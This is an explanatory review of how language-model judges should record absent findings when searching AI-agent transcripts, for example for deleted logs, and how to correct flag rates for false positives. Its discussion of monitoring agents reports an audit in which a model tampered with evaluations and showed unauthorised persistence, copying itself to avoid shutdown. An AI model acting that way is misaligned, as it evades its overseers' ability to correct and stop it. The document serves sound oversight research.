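- Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, ran the whole benchmark on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It scored 0.59 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and unwarranted abstentions.

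These three results use different measures, so they don't show a trend. They also come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems of 2026.

### Registering the problem and answering anyway

Liu and colleagues argue that models often fail to abstain even when something in their processing marks the question as unanswerable. They gave five reasoning models maths problems with missing or contradictory information, and the models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented information it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge. Other times it reasoned in circles until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

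The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. When they asked why the problem was unanswerable, the model also gave many correct explanations, but this is weaker evidence because the question reveals that something is wrong with the problem.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present somewhere in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose its answer.

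Liu and colleagues put the signal to work by monitoring it during the reasoning and steering the model towards abstaining when it suggested an unanswerable problem. These are their results on the harder of two sets of problems:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems | With steering | Right on answerable problems | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
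| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Abstention rose sharply, while accuracy on the answerable problems fell by less than 3 points. Some of the extra abstentions were correct but made for the wrong reason. With steering, Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the unanswerable problems but correctly explained what was wrong with only 69% of them.

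Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and subtracted it from the highest score among all the others. If this margin is positive, the model is leaning towards an answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model wrote in 97.6% of cases.

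They then trained adjustable gates that could turn each component down, to find which components most affected the margin. Typically about 5% of the components, which the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit, accounted for most of the effect. Components that push towards answering tend to act in the earlier layers. Those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering. Greatly amplifying the early components almost eliminated unwarranted abstentions, but amplifying the late ones even a thousandfold left many unwarranted answers.

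Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account well. Switching off the components that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often and made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The margin also favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, which a general bias towards answering would not produce. A small classifier that read the circuit's components separately, instead of their sum, cut these unwarranted abstentions to 12.7% and raised the share of correct decisions from about 69% to 81%. So the models contain better information about when to abstain than their behaviour reflects. Using it requires access to a model's internals, which researchers who use a commercial judge usually don't have.

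For searches, it matters most that the study counted "No" as well as "Yes" as a first token that starts an answer. A judge that correctly reports a null result and one that falsely reports a log deletion therefore both commit to an answer. The circuit may help explain why a judge doesn't answer "cannot tell", but it can't explain why a judge answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

### Noticing what is missing

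*AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* (2025) examines whether models notice that text has been removed from a document. It attributes their difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text while processing one part, because attention can draw only on text that is there.

Work on unanswerable questions partly tests this idea. Some of the problems that Liu and colleagues used had a key piece of information removed, and one of the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues used had a supporting document removed. In both studies, signals inside the models distinguished these cases from answerable ones fairly well. Missing text can therefore leave a detectable trace, which counts against the idea as a general account of absence.

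But in those cases the question points to what is missing. One problem asks for the result of an operation it never defines, so the model is given the operation's symbol without a definition. If someone removes a line from the middle of a poem, the remaining lines may contain nothing that points to the gap. The attention explanation could still be right about gaps of that kind. It also predicts that models should notice a gap more easily if a visible marker replaces the missing text.

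Most of the researcher's search doesn't depend on noticing that something is missing, because a command that deletes a log appears in the transcript. The search is harder if the agent removed a log indirectly and the only sign is its absence from a later directory listing. Giving the judge a list of the log files that should exist could help, because it could then check for each name instead of having to notice that one is missing.

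### Training that rewards abstention

Two papers from October 2026 set a reward for abstaining during training. Terven and colleagues give 1 - t points for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and -t for a wrong answer. Arora and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Both rules rescale the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues. Multiplying that rule's points by (1 - t) gives Terven's scores, and adding t to each of those gives Arora's, with t written as c.

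Arora and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning with such a reward sometimes produced a model that always abstained. In a simple maze task, this happened whenever the reward for giving up was 0.3 or more, while a reward of 0.1 drove the rate of giving up towards zero. Once a model abstains on nearly all of its attempts, it has almost no successes to learn from, so the training signal that could correct the problem fades.

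Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises (1 - c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error). The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so training still strongly encourages attempts from a model that almost never succeeds. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on maths problems with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and not guessing. On problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points.

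The model avoided about 23 errors for each right answer it lost. But it had at most 20.9% of the problems right to begin with, so it lost at least one in seven of its right answers. Abstentions rose by about 73 percentage points. Abstaining this often is appropriate when most of the problems are too hard for the model, but it would be far too often on material the model can mostly handle.

The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model scored 0.47 with a fairly bold instruction and 0.68 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary Qwen model. In the game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding safe play raised completed games from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks, which are closer to searching a transcript with hundreds of steps.

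Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B in several ways to answer factual questions or abstain, but the differences between versions were too inconsistent across repeated runs to show that any change helped. The questions required short answers from memory, and extended reasoning was switched off, so the model could not work on a question, get stuck and then abstain. They also point out that if every answer in a batch is an attempt, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and cancels out. A model that never abstains therefore gets no direct signal from the penalty to do so.

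A separate selector worked better than a simpler filter that used the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, adjusted to match its past accuracy. The original model wrote an answer, and a second version of it, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system answered 30.9% of questions with the selector and 20.2% with the filter. Of the answers it gave, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter.

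The gain in answers came almost entirely from the higher threshold, where the simpler filter let through only two answers out of 2,000. At the 65% threshold, the two systems answered about the same number of questions, and the selector made fewer mistakes. On a second collection, NQ-Open, the selector again beat the filter on average but scored slightly below zero, the score a system would get by never answering. The researchers had set the selector's estimates using TriviaQA questions, and those estimates didn't transfer well enough to make answering worthwhile.

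The researcher could add a selector to her search by having a second model review each "yes" before it reaches her. She would have to set its threshold on transcripts like hers, given what happened on NQ-Open. Training her judge to abstain is riskier, because neither paper tested a search in which "none" was the right answer. The training might change the judge's false findings to "cannot tell", which would save her work, but it might equally change correct null results to "cannot tell". She could find out only by running the judge on transcripts she already knows to be clean.

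## Giving the output format a place for an empty result

A judge may correctly decide that a transcript contains no log deletion but be unable to report this if the program that reads its reply requires a format with no place for "none".

### How a required field forces content

These replies usually come in JSON, a text format of named fields and their values. A schema lists the fields, the kind of value each takes and which ones the model must fill in. Suppose the researcher's schema has three required fields: a description of the finding, a quotation from the transcript, and a severity of "low", "medium" or "high". For a clean transcript, the judge could write "no log deletion found" as the description and leave the quotation blank, since the schema accepts empty text. But it has to choose a severity, and the mildest option is "low". A program that counts records by severity then reports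 one low-severity log deletion.

If the provider enforces the schema, the judge can't leave out the severity. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, distinguishes two settings. The older one, JSON mode, ensures only that the reply is valid JSON. The newer one, Structured Outputs, also makes the reply follow the schema, and *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's announcement of the setting, describes the match as exact. The guarantee covers only the form of the reply, so a reply that follows the schema can still contain an invented quotation.

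Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes the risk more explicitly. Fields are optional by default, but developers can mark them as required to "force the model to provide a value". If the prompt doesn't contain enough context, the model bases its response mainly on its training data. In a search, the model would then report a finding that didn't come from the transcript.

*Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes what looks like an example. A developer asked GPT-5.2 to extract invoice data and to leave every field at its default value if there was nothing meaningful to extract. When the input was empty or meaningless, the model filled the form with invented values. The developer saw this in OpenAI's web playground but couldn't reproduce it by calling the model directly, so the thread shows at most that this can happen.

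In Barali and Paudel's tests on documents with nothing to list, most of the false entries appeared even when the output format didn't require a minimum number of entries. A schema that allows an empty result therefore removes one cause of false findings, but the judge can still produce them.

A refusal is another reply that doesn't belong in the form. Willison points out in *OpenAI structured outputs* that OpenAI returns a separate "refusal" message if the model declines a request on safety grounds. For example, a judge might decline to read a transcript about hacking. The researcher's program should record this as a failed search, because the judge hasn't examined the transcript.

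### Five designs that can hold "none"

Each of these designs gives the judge a way to report a null result:

| Design | Entry for a clean transcript | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | A list of findings with nothing in it | The judge has no details to fill in | The list doesn't show why it is empty |
| Nullable field | "Quotation: null" | Every record has the same fields | Null can mean absent, unknown or not applicable |
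| Yes/no field before the details | "Deletion: no" | The answer is explicit | Doubtful cases have no place, and later fields can contradict the answer |
| Status code | "Status: none found" | Different kinds of blank get different codes | Someone has to define the codes, and the judge has to apply them correctly |
| Reserved text | "no answer" | It works in a plain-text reply | The program may not recognise other wordings |

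The easiest way to fix the researcher's schema is to allow an empty list. She can keep her three required fields and ask for a list of records instead of exactly one. The judge then adds one record for each deletion and returns an empty list for a clean transcript. But an empty list has no room for an explanation, so she couldn't tell whether the judge considered the clearing of a temporary folder and correctly dismissed it, or overlooked that part of the transcript.

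A nullable field can hold "null", a marker for no value, in place of text or a number. *Controlled generation JSON output with null values*, a code sample for Google's models, uses null for abstentions, when the model doesn't have enough context for a meaningful response. If the researcher also uses null to mean that there was no deletion to quote, she needs another field to tell the two apart.

Making a field nullable is different from letting the model leave it out. In *Make Structured Output not return null fields*, a post on Google's developer forum, T_L2 complained that Gemini returned optional fields as null when it could have saved output by omitting them. For a search, an explicit null is worth the extra output, because a missing field could mean that the model skipped the question.

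Dubois and colleagues' refusal detector first records whether the assistant refused, as a yes/no field, and then the type of refusal, with "no refusal" as one of the types. If there was no refusal, a judge that fills in the fields in order has already answered "no" when it reaches the second, so it should be less likely to look for a refusal to describe. On 400 labelled transcripts, the detector's yes/no answers scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls with both misses and false flags. It also chose the right type 99% of the time. These results show that the format is workable, but not that the order of the fields improved accuracy.

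The two fields can still contradict each other. The schema accepts "no" followed by "partial refusal", and any text as the type, including a type that doesn't exist. A program that reads these records should check that the fields agree and ask the judge again if they don't.

A status code can distinguish more outcomes than yes and no. An April 2026 reply to *Structured output generating meaningless data* suggested a required status of either "extracted" or "insufficient_info", with the other fields nullable. This gives the model a valid way to report that the input was useless. But the researcher needs more than two codes, because a clean transcript and an unreadable one both have nothing to extract and would both be marked "insufficient_info".

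Reserved text is useful when the reply is a sentence or short answer with no fields. The text must not be a possible real answer. For example, "No" would be a poor choice if some of the questions are yes/no questions.

### How Inspect Scout records an absence

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for running detectors, which it calls scanners, over transcripts. Dubois and colleagues use it throughout their guide. According to Meridian Labs' *Custom Scanners*, part of the tool's current documentation, a detector can return any type of value, such as true, false, a number or a list. Scout can therefore record a null result, but one of the documented examples mixes null results with failures.

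The example asks a judge whether an agent became confused while solving a puzzle, and tells it to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". A short program then looks at the first word. It records "true" if the word is "yes" and "false" if it is anything else. It also records "false" if it can't find a first word, as when the reply is empty or starts with a symbol. Applying these rules to some possible replies gives the following:

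| Start of the judge's reply | Recorded value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "No, the agent..." | False | The judge found no confusion |
| "Unclear, because..." | False | The judge could not decide |
| "I cannot assess this" | False | The judge refused to do the search |
| An empty reply | False | The search failed |
| "Yes" in bold, marked with asterisks | False | The judge found confusion |

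These are realistic replies. Dubois and colleagues give "I cannot assess this" as an example of a judge's refusal to analyse a transcript, and they warn that formatting can interfere with reading a score out of text. The program saves the full reply as an explanation, so a person could find the mistakes by rereading every "false", but not by only counting the values.

Meridian Labs uses the example to show how detectors work at a low level, and recommends a ready-made detector, described in its *LLM Scanner*, for most purposes. The judge explains its assessment first, then gives its answer on a last line in a fixed format. For answers with several fields, Scout checks the reply against a schema and requests another if it doesn't fit.

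The same page has three versions of a detector for problems in security tests, and they differ in whether they can record "none":

- The first has a true/false field for a misconfigured environment and a count of tool errors. A clean transcript gets "false" and 0.
- The second has one category, either "misconfiguration" or "tool_error", and a reason. It can't record a clean transcript, because the judge must choose one of the two problems.
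- The third asks for a list of such records. It keeps the same two categories, but a clean transcript can now have an empty list.

In another example on the page, the judge has to report the number of tool errors and describe their most common causes. The description is required even when the number is zero. A blank one would fit the schema, but the instructions don't mention that option, and a judge might take the request for causes as a hint that there were errors.

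A clean transcript may also disappear when Scout puts the results in a table. Meridian Labs' *Results* explains that each finding gets its own row by default, so a transcript with three findings has three rows. If Scout applies the same rule to an empty list, a clean transcript has no row, and neither does one that nobody scanned. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the setting that produces one row per transcript. Scout also has a separate column for errors and a field that shows whether it scanned every transcript, so she can check for failures before counting absences.

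Even a detector that runs without an error may have had nothing to read. To save time, Scout loads only the types of message or event that a detector requests. One documented detector counts swear words in the assistant's messages and returns 0 when there are none. If its author changed it to request only events, the list of messages would be empty, and the count would presumably be 0 for every transcript.

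### Labels for doubtful and inapplicable cases

Scout's example detector looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested. It allows the answer "unsure" but scores it as 0.5 when converting answers to numbers, so an abstention counts as half a finding. The researcher should keep the original answers and count the unsure ones separately.

"Not applicable" covers a different case, in which the question makes no sense for the transcript. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) describes a Scout detector that checks whether a model's final answer follows from its written reasoning. The judge labels each transcript as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. It works through a fixed list of checks, starting with whether there is a final answer. If there isn't, the label is "not applicable". Without this label, the judge would have to count a missing answer as either consistent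 or inconsistent.

In a test on 60 transcripts, the detector found every case where the question didn't apply, and 87.5% of its uses of the label were correct. The set contained only eight such cases, so these figures are rough.

The list of checks has no equivalent for missing reasoning. Santano found that GPT-5.4 had returned no reasoning because its default setting had switched reasoning off, and she removed the model from the results. If she had kept it, the judge might well have chosen "absent reasoning", a label meant for text that doesn't engage with the question. That label counts as an inconsistency, so a mistake in collecting the data could have looked like a fault in the model.

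Santano's choice of judge also shows that a reply in a valid format can still miss inconsistencies. She dropped DeepSeek V4 Flash because its replies often didn't fit the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced valid replies but missed many inconsistencies. She chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the study, which did better but identified none of the five test cases of reasoning that contradicted itself.

### Two answers that programs misread

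A program that reads only part of a judge model's reply can mistake a null result for a finding. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hallucinations, which in their main dataset are statements that a source text doesn't support. To label some of their training examples, they had Qwen2.5-32B judge other models' responses and return a JSON list of unsupported passages. Sometimes Qwen listed a passage and then withdrew it in the prose after the JSON.

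In one case, the response summarized an article about *Rolling Stone*. The judge listed the sentence "The magazine issued an apology", then explained that the article supported it and that it was not a hallucination. The program read only the list, so the sentence stayed in the data as a hallucination. Bar-Shalom and colleagues estimate that this happened to 49 of 2,967 flagged passages, or 1.7%. They consider it a minor problem compared with the judge's more common mistake of flagging supported statements and maintaining that they were hallucinations.

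Asking for the explanation first and the list last should prevent most of these errors, because the judge can then revise its conclusion before it writes the part that the program reads. Dubois and colleagues recommend this order. Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations can add wrongful rejections, but their prompts asked for the verdict first, so the finding may not apply here.

The LEMON program could also make the opposite mistake. It discarded any passage that it couldn't find word for word in the response, so if the judge misquoted the only unsupported passage, the response would end up with no flags. Bar-Shalom and colleagues checked 220 flagged passages and found that all matched the response exactly. However, the program had already removed any that didn't match, so this check can't show how many real findings the program discarded.

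Bar-Shalom and colleagues' audit of 90 responses also shows that a judge may return an empty list for some tasks but hardly ever for others, even when the format always allows one. The judge flagged nothing in 17 of 30 summaries, but it flagged something in 28 of 30 answers to questions and in all 30 descriptions of businesses. Some of those flags were correct, but most of the false flags they found were in these two tasks.

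Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) found in *TyDI QA-WANA* that models did not always use the text reserved for an empty result. Their benchmark has about 28,000 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa, each paired with a Wikipedia article that may not contain the answer. The share of questions without an answer ranges from 48% in Farsi to 83% in Tajik. The researchers prompted two Gemini models to respond "no answer" when the article did not contain one. Sometimes the models instead wrote "I can't find an answer to this question", in English or in the language of the question. A program that accepted only the reserved text would have marked these correct null results as wrong.

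Riley and colleagues added a second step to catch replies that report no answer in other words. The program first checks whether the reply is "yes", "no", "no answer" or a passage from the article. If it is none of these, the program asks the same model whether the reply means that it found no answer. One example in this second prompt is a plain "No", which does not count as a null result because it could answer a yes/no question. Riley and colleagues describe the step as very effective but give no error rate.

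They also recommend separate scores for questions with and without an answer. On the Armenian development questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.0 out of 100 on those without an answer and 39.5 on those with one. The combined score of 74.8 hides this difference because about three quarters of the questions have no answer.

### Codes for why a list is empty

The codes "nil known" and "not asked" for empty allergy lists come from FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health records. FHIR has a field for the reason that a list is empty, and the field has four more codes:

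- "Withheld" means that the sender left out the contents for reasons of privacy or confidentiality.
- "Unavailable" means that nobody can obtain the information, for example because the patient is unconscious.
- "Not started" means that work on the list has yet to begin.
- "Closed" means that the list is no longer relevant or in use.

A record may include one of these reasons only if its list is empty. Software can enforce this rule by rejecting, for example, a record that contains both a penicillin allergy and "nil known".

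The researcher can also apply FHIR's rule against asserting "nil known" by default. In her search, the program should record "no" only when the judge has explicitly answered "no". Scout's confusion example instead fills in "false" whenever it doesn't recognise the reply.

The codes themselves fit her search less well. None covers a finding that fell below the threshold for reporting. "Unavailable" comes closest to "cannot tell", but it describes information that nobody could get, while a judge may have a complete transcript and still be unable to decide whether a deletion was deliberate.

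### A record for the log-deletion search

The researcher could combine a status field with detail fields that can be null. Her program first checks which tools the agent had. If the agent had no way to change files, the question doesn't apply and the program skips the transcript. Otherwise, it sends the transcript to the judge and records whether the judge returned one of the three allowed answers, "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". After a "yes", the program sends a second request for the judge to quote the command, and a second model estimates how likely the finding is to be correct. The program reports the finding only if the estimate is at least 50%, an illustrative threshold.

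Here are the records for three transcripts:

| Field | Transcript 412 | Transcript 587 | Transcript 733 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search | Completed | Failed | Completed |
| Steps sent to the judge | 212 of 212 | 96 of 96 | 145 of 145 |
| Judge's full reply | "No" | "I cannot assess this" | "Yes" |
| Verdict | No | Null | Yes |
| Quotation | Null | Null | The command that cleared a temporary build folder |
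| Estimated chance of being correct | Null | Null | 12% |
| Reported as a finding | No | No | No |

All three transcripts would be blank in a list of reported findings, but only transcript 412 has a null result. For transcript 587, the judge refused to do the task, so the program marked the search as failed, not as "cannot tell". In transcript 733, the judge mistook routine cleanup for log deletion, and the finding fell below the threshold. The record keeps the judge's "yes", so the researcher can look at the command herself and check whether the threshold is hiding real deletions.

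Four of the fields are enough to separate the five states that a blank can stand for:

| State | Question applies | Search | Verdict | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and found none | Yes | Completed | No | No |
| Found something below the threshold | Yes | Completed | Yes | No |
| Not searched, or search failed | Yes | Not started or failed | Null | No |
| Not applicable | No | Not started | Null | No |
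| Could not decide | Yes | Completed | Cannot tell | No |

The program should also accept a reported finding, which has "yes" in both the verdict and the last column, and reject any other combination. For example, a failed search with a verdict of "no" would point to a bug like the one in Scout's example. The record has eight fields, but for a clean transcript the judge writes a single word. The program fills in the rest, so the judge has no empty field that it might fill unnecessarily.

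## Keeping absence from turning into a small score or rate

A record for every transcript separates searches that found nothing from searches that failed, but most readers will see only one number for all 1,000 transcripts. If a few records are wrong, an average or percentage can make it look as if a small amount of log deletion occurred.

### Why errors at the bottom of a scale push the average up

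Suppose the researcher asks her judge for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a yes or no, with 1 meaning that the agent deleted no logs. No agent did, so every score should be 1. The judge gives 950 transcripts a 1, 40 a 2 and 10 a 3. The mean is

(950 × 1 + 40 × 2 + 10 × 3) / 1,000 = 1.06

On a scale that starts at 1, a transcript that should get a 1 can only be misscored too high, so every such error raises the mean. Errors partly cancel in the middle of the scale, where a transcript that should get a 5 may get a 4 or a 6. Collecting more transcripts doesn't reduce this floor effect at the bottom.

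Turning the score into a fraction can make it more misleading. Dividing 1.06 by 10 gives 0.106, which looks like a tenth of the worst possible behaviour, but even 1,000 perfect scores of 1 would give 0.10. The right conversion is (score - 1)/9, which turns 1 into 0, 10 into 1, and 1.06 into 0.007. Rescaling can't remove that remaining 0.007, because it comes from the judge's errors.

The size of the effect depends on how much the judge's scores vary. Suppose the correct score for a clean transcript is 1, the judge's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, and any score below 1 becomes 1. The floor turns the negative half of the errors into zero, and the positive half average about 0.8s, so errors add about 0.4s to the mean (exactly s divided by the square root of 2π). With s = 0.5, a set of clean transcripts would average 1.2, or 1.16 if scores are rounded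 to whole numbers.

This matters most when comparing agents. If one agent's transcripts are harder to read, the judge's scores for it may vary more, say with s = 0.5 instead of 0.25. That agent would then average 1.2 before rounding and the other 1.1, although neither deleted anything.

The researcher's scores don't fit a normal distribution. Normally distributed noise that gave 1% of her transcripts a 3 would give about a fifth of them a 2, but only 4% scored 2. Her judge apparently scores all but a few transcripts correctly. A few errors are easier to deal with than noise in every score, because she can read the 50 transcripts that scored above 1.

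*EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has evidence of a similar effect at the top of a scale. Its judge gave 57 conversations a mean score of 8.49 on a 1-to-10 scale, with most scores between 8 and 10. Under stricter yes/no criteria, the conversations that clearly passed moved up to 10, while the doubtful ones dropped sharply. Yes/no criteria might also let clean transcripts score at the bottom of a scale, but *EMPATH* didn't test that.

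### A published audit with a floor of 1

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids the floor effect by not averaging its scores. The company audited Beam, its open-weight language model, for four kinds of behaviour that could weaken human control. One of them, oversight subversion, includes disabling the logging of the model's own actions, which is close to the researcher's target. In each audit, a second model simulated the tools and services, then graded the transcript from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation). Each audited model went through 16 scenarios 20 times, for a total of 320 audits.

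The report gives the share of audits graded 7 or higher, so a grade of 1, or an occasional 2 or 3, doesn't raise the figure. Beam's rate was 0 for both oversight subversion and shutdown resistance, whereas a mean grade could not have been below 1. Reflection AI also excluded audits that had an invalid setup, never reached the decision point or lacked evidence of what happened, so these didn't count as absences.

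The cut-off discards information, because an audit graded 6 adds no more to the rate than one graded 1. A count of audits at each grade would show whether all 120 audits behind a rate of 0 were clean or some fell just below the cut-off.

Beam's other two rates are 0.1 for tampering with evaluations and 0.3 for unauthorised persistence, which includes copying itself elsewhere to keep running. They are easy to misread because one caption calls the measure a percentage. They must be proportions, meaning 10% and 30%, because a single audit out of 60 is already 1.7%. The whole 30% came from one of three scenarios, so Beam must have shown unauthorised persistence in most of that scenario's audits and in none of the audits of the other two.

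Even a score of 0 needs interpretation. By reading transcripts, Reflection AI learned that several of the other models scored 0 on the self-copying scenario because they didn't notice that the shutdown would cut their work short. Those models did not copy themselves, but the audit hadn't tested whether they would resist a temptation to do so.

### The false-positive floor under a rate

A yes/no judge has no scale to create a floor, but its false positives create one. The share of transcripts that it flags, the apparent rate, has two parts. It flags some of the transcripts that contain log deletion and some that don't:

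apparent rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 - specificity) × (1 - prevalence)

At zero prevalence, only the second part remains, the researcher's 2% of false flags. The table gives the expected results for larger numbers of real deletions, at the judge's sensitivity of 0.80.

| Transcripts with log deletion | Real flags | False flags | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 2.1% |
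| 10 | 8 | 19.8 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 9.8% |
| 200 | 160 | 16 | 17.6% |

The apparent rates in the first two rows are almost the same, so you can't tell from them whether an agent never deletes its logs or does so once in 1,000 transcripts. In the last two rows, the judge misses more cases than it falsely flags, so the apparent rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the prevalence at which the two errors balance, which for this judge is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%.

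When the target is rare, it is therefore more important for a judge to have few false positives than few misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion for Pinterest's daily measurements. Misses can lower the measured rate by at most the judge's miss rate, which is 20% for the researcher's judge. False positives can raise it with no such limit. If one of her 1,000 transcripts contained a deletion, the apparent rate would be about 21 times the true one. Pinterest's team writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping misses within a set limit.

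The same arithmetic applies to reading the flags one at a time. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using language models to check each day's news for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. If the models miss the event 1% of the time and falsely report it on 1% of other days, ten out of eleven alarms are false. Kucharski calls the 1% error rate optimistic, and it comes from a test of short summaries, not searches.

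### Subtracting the floor

If the researcher knows her judge's error rates, she can work backwards from the apparent rate. Rearranging the formula gives

apparent rate = (1 - specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

She subtracts the floor, 1 - specificity, and divides by the last bracket:

prevalence = (apparent rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it works only if the judge flags items with the target more often than items without it. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

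With 20 flags, the corrected prevalence is (0.02 + 0.98 - 1)/0.78 = 0. With 26 flags, it is 0.006/0.78, or 0.8%, which is about eight transcripts. The judge would catch six of those eight, which accounts for the six flags above the 20 expected from false positives alone.

26 flags are weak evidence that anyone deleted a log. The number of false flags varies by chance, and about one in nine clean sets of 1,000 transcripts would produce 26 or more. Chance can also lower the number. With 15 flags, the corrected prevalence is -0.6%, which is impossible as a share of transcripts but normal as an estimate when the true share is zero.

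Most people would report the -0.6% as 0. That is reasonable for a single search, but it creates a new floor effect when the results of many searches are averaged, because the errors below zero have been removed while those above it remain. It is better to average the uncorrected counts, or to keep the negative estimates until after averaging.

### What 100 known-empty controls can show

So far the researcher has known her judge's specificity exactly. In practice she has to measure it with known-empty controls, which are items she knows do not contain the target. She could read 100 transcripts in full, confirm that none contains log deletion, and run the judge on them. If it flags two, she estimates its specificity at 98%.

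The controls should resemble the transcripts being searched. Transcripts in which the agent couldn't change any files would certainly contain no log deletion, but they would also contain no routine cleanup for the judge to mistake for it. The measured specificity would therefore be too high, and the corrected rate would still count some false flags as deletions. Dobi and colleagues draw their validation items with the same random sampling as the items they measure, because a set chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates.

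Two false positives in 100 controls are also very little data. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.24% to 7.0%. The choice of a value within this range changes the answer completely:

| False-positive rate | Corrected prevalence with 20 flags | Corrected prevalence with 26 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 7.0% | -6.8% | -6.0% |

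If the judge's false-positive rate is at the low end, most of the flags are real. If it is at the high end, we would expect the judge to flag about 70 clean transcripts by mistake, which is more than the 20 or 26 it flagged in total.

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. The variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

[a(1 - a)/n + (1 - P)² × Sp(1 - Sp)/m0 + P² × Se(1 - Se)/m1] / (Se + Sp - 1)²

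Here a is the apparent rate among n transcripts, P is the corrected prevalence, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The researcher measured Sp on m0 controls known to be empty and Se on m1 items that contain the target.

When P is close to zero, the third term nearly vanishes. For the researcher, the first term, from the transcripts, is 0.0196/1,000, and the second, from the controls, is 0.0196/100, so the controls contribute ten times as much uncertainty. Running the judge on another 10,000 transcripts would barely reduce the standard error, which is about 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the 2-point bias that the correction removes.

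Lee and colleagues adjust the formula for small samples to produce a 95% interval. If the judge also caught 80 of 100 items containing the target, the interval is 0 to 3.3% for 20 flags and 0 to 4.1% for 26. The upper ends are rough, because even if all 20 flags were real and the judge caught 80% of deletions, there would be only 25 deletions, or 2.5%. With 20 false positives among 1,000 controls, the interval for 20 flags is only 0 to 1.7%.

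They also recommend dividing the labelling work unevenly. A researcher starts with a small pilot, for example ten items of each kind, and uses the results to decide which kind needs more. For a rare target, the formula sends most of the effort to known-empty controls. (That is the best division for estimating a rate. To check that the search works at all, she needs planted positives too.)

With only 20 flags, the researcher can read the flagged transcripts, which is less work than using 1,000 controls. Reading them shows how many flags are false and which ones, while the correction only estimates the number. The correction is worth using when a search produces thousands of flags, or when nobody is allowed to read the items.

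### How the correction performs on real judges

Several papers from 2026 have applied the correction to judges or similar detectors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) studied security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its detector flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a validation set of 200, the detector had caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and passed 129 of 137 harmless ones. The correction barely changed the estimated prevalence, raising it to 26.5%.

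The paper attributes the small change to the detector's high specificity (94.2%), but that is only part of the reason. The detector's false positives and false negatives cancel out at a prevalence of about 25%, which is very near the rate the detector reported. If the same detector had flagged 6% of the skills, the correction would have cut that to 0.3%. A small correction at one rate is therefore not evidence that the detector's raw figures are accurate at another.

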